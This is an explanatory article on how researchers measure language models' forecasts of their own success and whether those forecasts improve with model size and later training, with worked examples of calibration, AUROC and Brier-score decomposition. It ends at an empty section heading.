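# Whether language models' assessment of their own capabilities improves with scale and reasoning training

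## What is capability self-assessment, and how is it measured?

Capability self-assessment is a language model's estimate of whether it can succeed at a given task or question. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a user can ask it how likely it is to succeed. The estimate matters when a failed attempt has consequences, because a model that could predict which tasks it would fail could decline them or pass them to a person.

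Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models 1,140 tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench, each of which was to write a Python function that fits a given description. They asked for a percentage chance of success before the models wrote any code. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". This percentage is an in-advance forecast. An experimenter could instead let the model write the function, show it the code and ask how likely the code is to be correct, which would give after-the-fact confidence. The literature often calls both percentages "confidence", but they estimate different things.

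Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguish whether a finished answer is correct, which is a question about the world, from whether the model will answer correctly, which is a question about the model. They sampled 30 answers from a model to each trivia question. If 20 are right, the ideal forecast for that question is about 67%, although each individual answer is either right or wrong.

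### Why judging an answer is easier

A finished answer can contain evidence that it is wrong, such as a visible slip in a calculation or a name that doesn't fit a clue in the question. Before the attempt, the model has only the question from which to predict where it would go wrong. However, models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes errors harder to detect. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

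Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, had seven models rate the same problems in factual recall, logic and mathematics before and after attempting them. Kale scored the ratings by AUROC (explained below), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting of successes from failures. AUROC rose after the attempt in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject. Most gains were small, between 0.01 and 0.08, and many were within the spread of the repeated runs. The one large gain was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, from 0.50 to 0.79. The only decline was for the same model on logic, from 0.77 to 0.70.

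This advantage is less reliable on longer tasks. Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix bugs in real software projects, and AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first step for only four of them. They also cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. Models therefore do not always use the extra evidence a finished answer provides, and good results on judging finished answers do not show that a model can forecast its performance well.

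Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they can solve a short task in their hidden reasoning and then "forecast" a result they already have. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero on their single-step tasks.

### Ways of obtaining an estimate

Asking the model for a number is one of four common methods. Another calculates confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token at every step. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. Wording still affects the score, because answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability even when both are right. Kadavath and colleagues avoid this problem with a follow-up question. They give the model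 the original question and a proposed answer, then ask it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it assigns to "(A)" is P(True), its confidence in the answer after the answer has been proposed.

A researcher can also sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree. If eight out of ten attempts at a sum give 42, the confidence estimate for 42 is 80%. This method measures consistency, so the estimate will also be high for a wrong answer if the model has learned a popular misconception and consistently repeats it.

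The remaining method trains a separate predictor on a record of the model's successes and failures. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output, or head, to the model and trained it to give P(IK), for "I know": the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, with no answer in view. A question with 20 right answers out of 30 went into the training data as 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", and the training adjusted the whole model along with the head. A probe is a lighter version that leaves the model as it is. Kale's probes compute

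$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, $w$ and $b$ are weights fitted to the record, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about success. It does not show that the model draws on this information when someone asks.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes to say how confident it is. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, so it is often the only option with commercial systems. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a tenth of the probability range. When models can choose any percentage, their answers can still cluster on a few values. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs*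 (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 75% of the replies on a 0–100 scale fell on three values.

Token probabilities and agreement usually need an answer to score. Heads, probes and stated numbers can also be used before the model attempts an answer, so most of the evidence on models' forecasts comes from them.

These methods can give different results for the same model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated and token confidence in five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. Stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. On four easier tests, neither measure consistently had the lower calibration error, so the MMLU-Pro result is not a fixed property of the models. Probes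 also tend to outperform stated confidence. In Kale's five open models, the best probe raised the AUROC of in-advance estimates by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the subject. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a larger gap in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was barely better than chance.

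In Kim and Kang's experiment, whether token probability or stated confidence looked like the better estimate depended on the text placed before the answer. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the preceding text when they read the answer's token probability. Token confidence had an average AUROC of .568 after a bare question and .757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, while stated confidence stayed at .702. These results are a reason not to assume that the internal signal is more accurate than the stated number. Researchers who report that self-assessment improved therefore need to specify which estimate improved.

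### Scoring the estimates

Suppose a model makes forecasts for ten tasks and then attempts them. The numbers here are invented.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | failure | 0.81 |
| 5 | 70% | success | 0.09 |
| 6 | 70% | failure | 0.49 |
| 7 | 70% | failure | 0.49 |
| 8 | 70% | failure | 0.49 |
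| 9 | 40% | success | 0.36 |
| 10 | 40% | failure | 0.16 |

Overconfidence is the mean predicted probability of success minus the actual success rate. Here the model's forecasts average 72% and it succeeds on 50% of the tasks, so its overconfidence is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22.

Calibration is agreement between stated chances and observed frequencies: of the tasks given 70%, about 70% should succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the shortfall. It groups similar forecasts, takes the gap between average forecast and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The four tasks at 90% succeeded 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The four at 70% succeeded 25% of the time, a gap of 0.45. The two at 40% succeeded half the time, a gap of 0.10, this time because the forecast was too low. So

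$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.26.$$

ECE is larger than overconfidence here because ECE counts the gap at 40% as an error, whereas in the overall average that gap offsets some of the excess confidence elsewhere. With real data, the researcher has to choose how to group the forecasts, usually into ten groups. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of forecasts in each group, while Kim and Kang divided the scale into equal intervals.

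Discrimination is the ability to assign higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Suppose a model's forecasts were 90%, 90%, 90%, 70% and 40% for five tasks that succeeded, and 90%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 40% for five that failed. Pairing each success with each failure gives 25 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 13 of them and ties in 7, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.66.

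The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The last column adds up to 2.92, so the score is 0.292. A lower score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

Two other sets of forecasts for the same ten tasks and outcomes show how much the results of these measures can differ. In the first set, every forecast is 50%. The second lowers each original forecast by 22 percentage points, to 68%, 48% and 18%.

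| Measure | Original | Always 50% | Lowered by 22 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0 | 0.184 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Brier score | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.244 |

Forecasting 50% for every task gives perfect calibration and a better Brier score than the original forecasts, but it doesn't help in deciding which tasks to attempt. Lowering every forecast while keeping the tasks in the same order removes the overconfidence but doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on that order. A paper that reports only one of these measures can therefore leave out the property a reader cares about. All of these measures can also improve just because a model succeeds more often.

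### Training and scale

Developers build a modern language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, producing a base model. This objective rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, so there is some reason to expect a base model's token probabilities to be calibrated. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests and good responses. Preference training, usually through RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or DPO (direct preference optimization), pushes it towards responses that people prefer, or that a reward model trained on their preferences scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use heavily to produce reasoning models, lets the model attempt problems and rewards it when a checker finds the final answer correct. In its basic form,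 the reward depends only on the answer, so honestly expressing doubt does not increase it.

In this literature, "scale" can mean model size or general capability across model generations. Kadavath and colleagues compared four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models shared the same architecture and training setup, so a difference between them is fairly good evidence about the effect of size. Barkan and colleagues compared successive commercial models within each company's range, and ordered them by their average score on four benchmarks of coding, science and general knowledge. This approach covers the systems people use, whose parameter counts the developers mostly don't disclose. However, size, data and training methods all change together from one generation to the next, so a trend doesn't show which of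 them caused it.

The question is whether models assess their own capabilities more accurately as they grow, and how the later stages of training affect this accuracy. There are reasonable arguments for opposite expectations. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models judged their own answers better, and suggested that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them. Liu and colleagues found a fairly consistent association between model size and accurate self-assessment across the literature, but it rests on few data points, mostly from models under 9 billion parameters or from commercial models of undisclosed size.

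One might instead expect training for success to teach a model to sound sure. Kadavath and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. A model that has learned to commit to one answer may state high confidence in it whether or not it is right. Liu and colleagues consider the effect of these later training stages not yet well established.

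Both expectations could be correct, since the first is mostly about discrimination and the second about calibration. A model might get better at ranking tasks by its chance of success while all its estimates of that chance rise. Adding the 22 points back to the lowered forecasts in the table would shift them in a similar way.

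## When does a better score reflect better self-knowledge, and when only more successes?

Two hypothetical models both forecast an 80% chance of success on every task. The weaker one succeeds on 40% of the tasks and the stronger one on 75%, so overconfidence falls from 40 percentage points to 5 and the Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.19. Self-assessment hasn't improved, because the two models' forecasts are identical. AUROC stays at 0.5, which is chance level.

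Newer models usually succeed more often than older ones, so a better score in any comparison across generations may reflect only more successes. If every model puts its chance of success at 80% on every task, the models will look better calibrated as success rates rise towards 80% and underconfident once rates pass it.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score has a standard decomposition that separates the two effects. Put all tasks with the same forecast into a group. Let $p_k$ be the forecast in group $k$, $q_k$ the success rate there, $w_k$ the group's share of all tasks, and $\bar{y}$ the overall success rate. In each group a fraction $q_k$ of the tasks succeed, with squared error $(1-p_k)^2$, and the rest fail, with squared error $p_k^2$. The average error in the group is therefore

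$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Here $(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the squared calibration gap, and $q_k(1-q_k)$ is the error that would remain if the forecast matched the group's success rate exactly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) averages this over the groups, weighting each by its share $w_k$, and rearranges the result into three terms:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

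Reliability is the weighted average of the squared calibration gaps. The name is confusing, since lower is better: it measures miscalibration. Resolution is the weighted average of $(q_k-\bar{y})^2$. It measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and it is zero when every task gets the same forecast. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which depends only on how often the model succeeds. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the same split in terms of variance, with uncertainty as the total variance of the outcomes and resolution as the part of it that the forecasts account for. (If a group contains forecasts that are merely similar, the equation holds only approximately.)

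The uncertainty term in the Brier score is largest, at 0.25, when a model succeeds half the time. If a model improves from 20% to 50% success, this term rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so its Brier score can get worse even if its forecasts are as informative as before.

A skill score takes this into account by comparing the model with a forecaster that always states the model's own average success rate. That forecaster has perfect reliability and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term:

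$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an article on prediction tournaments, calls this kind of baseline a "lazy" forecaster and counts only a positive score as genuine skill. The comparison is somewhat harsh because a model's exact success rate can't be determined in advance.

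The table applies the decomposition to the invented pair and to the ten invented tasks from the previous section.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80%, succeeds on 40% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.67 |
| Always 80%, succeeds on 75% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Ten tasks, original forecasts | 0.092 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.292 | −0.17 |
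| Ten tasks, lowered by 22 points | 0.044 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.244 | 0.03 |

The skill score also rises, from −0.67 to −0.01, between two models with identical forecasts, so an increase that stays below zero may come entirely from extra successes. A positive value, however, shows that the forecasts carry some information about which tasks will succeed, because the score can't exceed zero unless they have some resolution.

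An example from outside AI shows how much the base rate can affect a Brier score. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) scores forecasts of whether a new word will appear in a given community in a given year. The event happens 90.2% of the time, so always forecasting 90.2% gives a Brier score of 0.088. In a second experiment with a lower base rate, the model's Brier score worsened from 0.067 to 0.115. The reliability term was negligible in both experiments, so worse calibration does not explain the change. Resolution fell by about 15% and the skill score fell from 0.24 to 0.13, and much of the remaining change came from the base rate.

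### Forecasts on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared small and frontier models on terminal tasks, which are done by typing commands to a computer, for example to configure a server or repair a code repository. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLITE, with 100 tasks, and the harder TB2.1, with 89. Each model saw only the task description and estimated its probability of success five times per task, and the researchers averaged the five estimates. The model then attempted each task 32 times, and the task's own checker graded every attempt.

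The small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, have 9 billion parameters each. The frontier model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion and uses 40 billion of them at a time. The paper reports success rates and overconfidence, which add up to the approximate mean forecast.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Overconfidence (points) | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLITE | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 80% |
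| TBLITE | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 77% |
| TBLITE | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 86% |
| TB2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 41 | 63% |
| TB2.1 | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 24 | 56% |
| TB2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | 15 | 77% |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are less able to anticipate their own success, but the forecasts on TBLITE give little support for this. GLM-5.2 is 25 points less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B because it succeeds 31 points more often, even though its forecasts are about 6 points higher. If it had made Qwen's forecasts, it would have been overconfident by about 7 points instead of 13. Tmax-9B on TBLITE and GLM-5.2 on TB2.1 both forecast a 77% chance of success on average, so the 7-point difference in their overconfidence comes entirely from their success rates.

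Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B after further training for terminal work, so differences between the two can't be an effect of size. On TBLITE, Tmax-9B is 16 points less overconfident, but about 13 of those points come from extra successes. On TB2.1, its success rate is 10 points higher, yet its forecasts are about 7 points lower, a change in the right direction. This is the best evidence in the table that anything changed besides the success rate, although it comes from one pair of models and 89 tasks.

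The forecasts also vary with the benchmark. Between TBLITE and TB2.1, Qwen's success rate fell by 20 points and its mean forecast by 17. The corresponding drops were 24 and 22 points for Tmax-9B, and 10 and 8 for GLM-5.2. The forecasts reflected most of the extra difficulty, about as well for the small models as for the large one, but they were wrong about the overall level of success.

A model's success rate depends partly on its harness, the software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. Suvarna and colleagues ran TBLITE with four different harnesses. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 43% of attempts with the harness used in the main experiments and 25% with another, while GLM-5.2 ranged from 73% to 84%. The forecasting prompt doesn't mention a harness, so the same forecasts would make Qwen either 37 or 55 points overconfident, and GLM-5.2 either 13 or 2. These success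 rates come from only three runs each, but the differences between harnesses are as large as many of the differences that papers attribute to self-assessment.

The Brier scores on TBLITE were about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.21 for GLM-5.2. Suvarna and colleagues scored the averaged forecast for a task against each individual attempt, as 1 or 0. A model that stated its own average success rate every time would therefore score that rate times its failure rate, which is 0.24 for Qwen, 0.25 for Tmax and 0.20 for GLM-5.2. The skill scores relative to these baselines are roughly −0.64, −0.21 and −0.06, so all three models did worse than their baselines, although GLM-5.2's shortfall is small enough that, with 100 tasks, it might be noise.

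Squared overconfidence accounts for almost all of these shortfalls. For Qwen it is 0.38² = 0.144, out of a shortfall of about 0.156. For the other two models the difference is also within about 0.01, not far from rounding error. The published averages fit two explanations. The models may have given nearly every task the same forecast. Or their forecasts may have tracked success but varied about twice as much as they should, so that a forecast 10 points higher went with a success rate only 5 points higher. In that case, the Brier score's penalty for the exaggeration would cancel the benefit of the information. An AUROC would help distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report one.

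Each explanation fits some individual tasks. On a TB2.1 task involving authentication over a websocket, Qwen and GLM-5.2 both forecast 88%, but Qwen solved it in none of its 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 in 26, the same pattern as in the invented pair. On another task, involving registering a model in a tracking tool, Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

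The same ambiguity affects confidence in finished answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions and then rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank with model size on standard tasks but stayed large on hard ones. They suggest that larger models are better calibrated, but the confidence ratings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with model size, so rising accuracy more likely explains most of the narrowing. On the hard tasks, the six main models were right only 27% to 52% of the time, so consistently high ratings would still leave a large gap.

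Another result from Bhattacharyya and colleagues shows that calibration alone can be misleading. Ratings of how pleasant the task was had a lower calibration error than confidence ratings but were nearly useless for predicting failure. The researchers traced this to the pleasantness ratings staying close to their average.

### What AUROC can and can't show

AUROC detects the problem in the invented pair because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. This makes it the natural check on whether self-assessment improved, but a higher AUROC doesn't prove better self-knowledge either.

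AUROC depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of success on every easy task and 30% on every hard one, and its success rates match. Its forecasts don't separate successes from failures within either group, so its AUROC is 0.5 on each. On an equal mixture of the two, the same forecasts give an AUROC of 0.81. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty will therefore produce higher figures than a uniform one. The mix can also change between models on the same benchmark, because tasks that were hard for an older model may all be easy for its successor.

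In practice, AUROC often rises with accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.84 between the two across 102 variants of open models, using a benchmark of 10,000 multiple-choice questions and taking confidence from token probabilities. Some Llama models were exceptions, with low accuracy but a high AUROC. Still, when AUROC increases across model generations, part of the increase probably comes with higher accuracy.

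Strong models are also hard to assess because they make few errors. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave five GPT models invented patient descriptions and asked them to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression-related impairment and rate their confidence. GPT-5.5 got all 108 trials with a right answer correct, so its AUROC was undefined because it had no failures to compare with its successes. The skill score is also undefined in this case, because its denominator is zero. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, 0.919, based on six errors. GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.786 based on four errors, so moving one error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would change the figure by 0.25. Nazzal takes the comparison to suggest that stronger models don't necessarily discriminate better. That may be right, but four or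 six errors can't establish it, especially since each description appeared in three wordings and the trials therefore weren't independent.

A strong model may also fail on different kinds of tasks than a weak one. If it fails only on tasks that look easy but contain a trap, its failures will be harder to foresee than those of a weak model that fails on anything difficult. The strong model's AUROC could then drop even if its knowledge of its own limits stayed the same or improved.

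Ties are a problem whenever models state their confidence as a number. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

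Tied pairs count as half, so heavy rounding pulls AUROC towards 0.5 and hides any finer ranking the model could have given. It also makes ECE unstable, because most groups are nearly empty. A new model might seem to have gained or lost self-knowledge when it only tends to round to different numbers. Dai and Wang found that the scale also affects the M-ratio, a measure explained below, which was higher for every model on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. When they restricted the scale to 60–100, the answers stayed bunched near the top.

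### The dispute over meta-d′

Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. Someone who is better at a task usually gives confidence ratings that better separate right answers from wrong ones, even if they are no better at self-monitoring. Psychologists usually correct for this with methods from signal detection theory, which models a choice between two options as a judgement based on noisy evidence.

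Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review produces some amount of evidence for "positive", and that the evidence from positive and negative reviews follows two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that labels 84% of positive reviews as positive, and 16% of negative ones, has a $d'$ of about 2. When the curves are far apart, more reviews fall well clear of the boundary, where answers are both safer and more confident. This is why AUROC tends to rise with $d'$.

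Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The M-ratio divides meta-$d'$ by the model's actual $d'$. At an M-ratio of 1, the model's confidence reflects all the evidence it used to choose its answer. At 0.7, its confidence reflects only some of that evidence.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend these measures wherever they apply. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three binary tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, whether a sentence was spoken or written, and whether a sentence is missing a "the". With at least 10,000 trials per model and task, AUROC closely followed $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks while the M-ratio showed no significant difference, so the differences in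 AUROC probably reflected task performance rather than self-monitoring. In one comparison, Mistral on spoken and written sentences had a lower AUROC but a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on sentiment. Between models doing the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. In their survey, Liu and colleagues also criticize AUROC for mixing task performance with the quality of monitoring.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects to using the M-ratio on open questions. A model that answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" isn't choosing between two options, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate $d'$. Researchers can still apply the measure by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of stimulus and the confidence level as the response. But then $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and the ratio is "pinned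 near 1 by construction". Any remaining variation reflects a difference in width between the two bell curves. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio this way. The objection also seems to apply to Dai and Wang, who define $d'$ from confidence and correctness.

In another experiment, Cacioli (2026), *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran one 8-billion-parameter model on the same 3,000 trivia questions at two levels of numerical precision. The M-ratio was unstable. On arts and literature questions it went from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest, although the AUROC ranking of the subjects was identical at both precisions. This instability arose partly because the M-ratio divides by $d'$, which was noisy and below 0.9 in every subject.

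Cacioli proposes an alternative measure for open questions, the fraction by which knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. This measure doesn't require a choice between two options, and it adjusts for the success rate. But it ranked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters exactly as AUROC did on both sets of questions, so its practical advantage isn't yet clear.

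The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Servajean and Servajean accept that the assumptions behind meta-$d'$ may fail on open questions, and Cacioli doesn't object to using it on two-option tasks. The choice of measure is fairly clear for forecasts made in advance. Most of the interesting tasks, such as writing a function or repairing a server, don't involve choosing between two options, so the M-ratio can't make the correction. The remaining option is to compare AUROC on the same tasks for every model, with some check on difficulty and success rates.

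The second version of Cacioli's paper reported that the least accurate of the four models had the most informative confidence. But the automatic grader had rejected many correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. After a correction, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped to third. A grader that misjudges one model more than another can therefore make them appear to differ in self-knowledge when they don't.

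### What a study needs to report

Before a trend across models can count as a gain in self-knowledge, a study should report at least the following:

- The success rate and the mean forecast of each model on the same tasks, so that a reader can see which of them moved.
- The Brier score next to its constant-forecast baseline for each model, or the reliability and resolution terms themselves.
- AUROC with its margin of error and the number of failures behind it, preferably also within bands of similar difficulty.
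- The confidence scale, and how many of the replies fall on the few most common values.
- How the grader decided what counts as a success, with a check that it is equally accurate for every model.

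## Do larger models know better which questions they can answer?

The most direct way to test the effect of size is to compare models from one family on familiar kinds of questions, such as trivia and school science. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with their four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. These were base models, so the results reflect pretraining alone.

### Size, examples and format

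Kadavath and colleagues first tested calibration on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of test tasks. The prompt gave each option a letter, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it assigned to that letter. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and the largest model was well calibrated. Calibration also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples (a "few-shot" prompt) instead of none. Higher accuracy probably doesn't explain all of this improvement, since calibration error was not noticeably lower on tasks where accuracy was higher, although this compares tasks rather than model sizes.

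The format of the question also had a large effect on calibration. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely. Giving the model twenty solved examples didn't fix this. In ordinary multiple choice, a model only has to compare the options with each other, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of them is right, which is closer to self-assessment.

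More recently, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also found that the largest models were the best calibrated. It tested models on facts about how things are related and measured their confidence from their probabilities. But the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma family, so the trend doesn't hold across generations.

Kadavath and colleagues then measured P(True), each model's confidence in an answer it had already written. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and short Python functions. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, although the largest model gave noticeably higher values to right answers than to wrong ones. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC. Larger models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, including among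 their own answers.

Brier scores are harder to interpret on arithmetic, mathematics and coding problems. The smallest models got almost all of these problems wrong, so they could score well just by giving every answer a low probability. The scores therefore improve little with model size.

The other measure is the gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the answers it approved, meaning those it gave a P(True) above 50%. This gap grew with size, which is why Kadavath and colleagues suggested that checking improves faster than answering. But the gap can grow just because accuracy does. For example, if a model approves 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and 5% of all its answers are right, then 14% of the approved ones are right, a gap of 9 points. If 40% of all its answers are right, then 67% of the approved ones are, a gap of 27 points, even though the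 model is no better at checking. The AUROC results are therefore better evidence that checking improved.

Kadavath and colleagues tried predicting whether a model would succeed from how much its sampled answers varied, since a model that gives the same answer every time usually knows the answer. On coding problems, the AUROC of this method fell as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that were all correct.

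### Training a forecast

To get forecasts before any answer, Kadavath and colleagues trained the P(IK) head on the model's hit rate over 30 attempts at each question. If the model answers a fraction $r$ of its attempts correctly, the cross-entropy loss for a forecast $p$ is

$$-\left[r \log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\right],$$

which is lowest when $p = r$. The training therefore pushes P(IK) towards the model's actual hit rate on each question.

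On trivia questions kept out of training, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. The AUROC measures how well the model's forecasts separated questions it got right in more than half of its attempts from all the others. Using many attempts reduces the effect of luck, so the AUROC is probably a bit higher than it would be for predicting individual attempts. The forecasts were also very well calibrated on these questions, though the smallest models had larger errors than the biggest. On new kinds of tasks, calibration was often poor at every size.

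These results show that a large model can learn to forecast its success, but they don't show what it would reply if a user asked whether it could answer a question. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training models to write their forecast as a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the head.

### Asking models directly

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied this question in six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Before a model answered a factual question, the researchers asked it, "Can you answer this question correctly?" They calculated its forecast from token probabilities, rather than asking it to write a percentage, by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

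The last two columns show how often "yes" was the more likely reply, first on questions the model went on to get right and then on those it got wrong.

| Model size | Accuracy | AUROC | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20% | 0.519 | 15% | 28% |
| 1.5B | 35% | 0.529 | 62% | 56% |
| 3B | 39% | 0.739 | 32% | 8% |
| 7B | 53% | 0.724 | 80% | 51% |
| 14B | 66% | 0.762 | 81% | 50% |
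| 32B | 68% | 0.819 | 92% | 62% |

The two smallest models were barely better than chance at ranking the questions, and the largest was fairly good. The small drop between 3B and 7B is probably noise, since there was a small rise between those sizes in a second experiment by Fu and colleagues.

Rising accuracy doesn't explain this pattern well. Between 1.5B and 3B, accuracy rose by only 4 points but AUROC rose by 0.21. Between 3B and 14B, accuracy rose by 27 points but AUROC rose by only 0.02. LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 74% of the questions correctly, more than any of the Qwen models, but its AUROC was 0.672, below that of the 3B Qwen model. A model's ability to recognize which questions it can answer is therefore at least partly separate from its ability to answer them.

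Better ranking also didn't make the yes-or-no replies more reliable. The 32B model favoured "yes" on 62% of the questions it got wrong, more than any smaller Qwen model. Combining the columns shows that it favoured "yes" on about 82% of all questions and got 68% right. The 3B model was too pessimistic, favouring "yes" on about 17% and getting 39% right. The largest model's forecasts are the most informative, but someone who acted on "yes" would still often be misled. A stricter threshold, such as requiring a 90% probability of "yes", might work better for the 32B model.

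Fu and colleagues use "base" for models they have not yet trained further. Their 7B base model is the instruct version, which had already had instruction tuning and preference training, and the other sizes are probably instruct versions too. The series therefore does not continue the 2022 experiments on models that had only been pretrained. Some of the jump between 1.5B and 3B could come from larger instruct models understanding an unusual request better, rather than knowing more about their own limits.

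### Does size bring the knowledge or the ability to report it?

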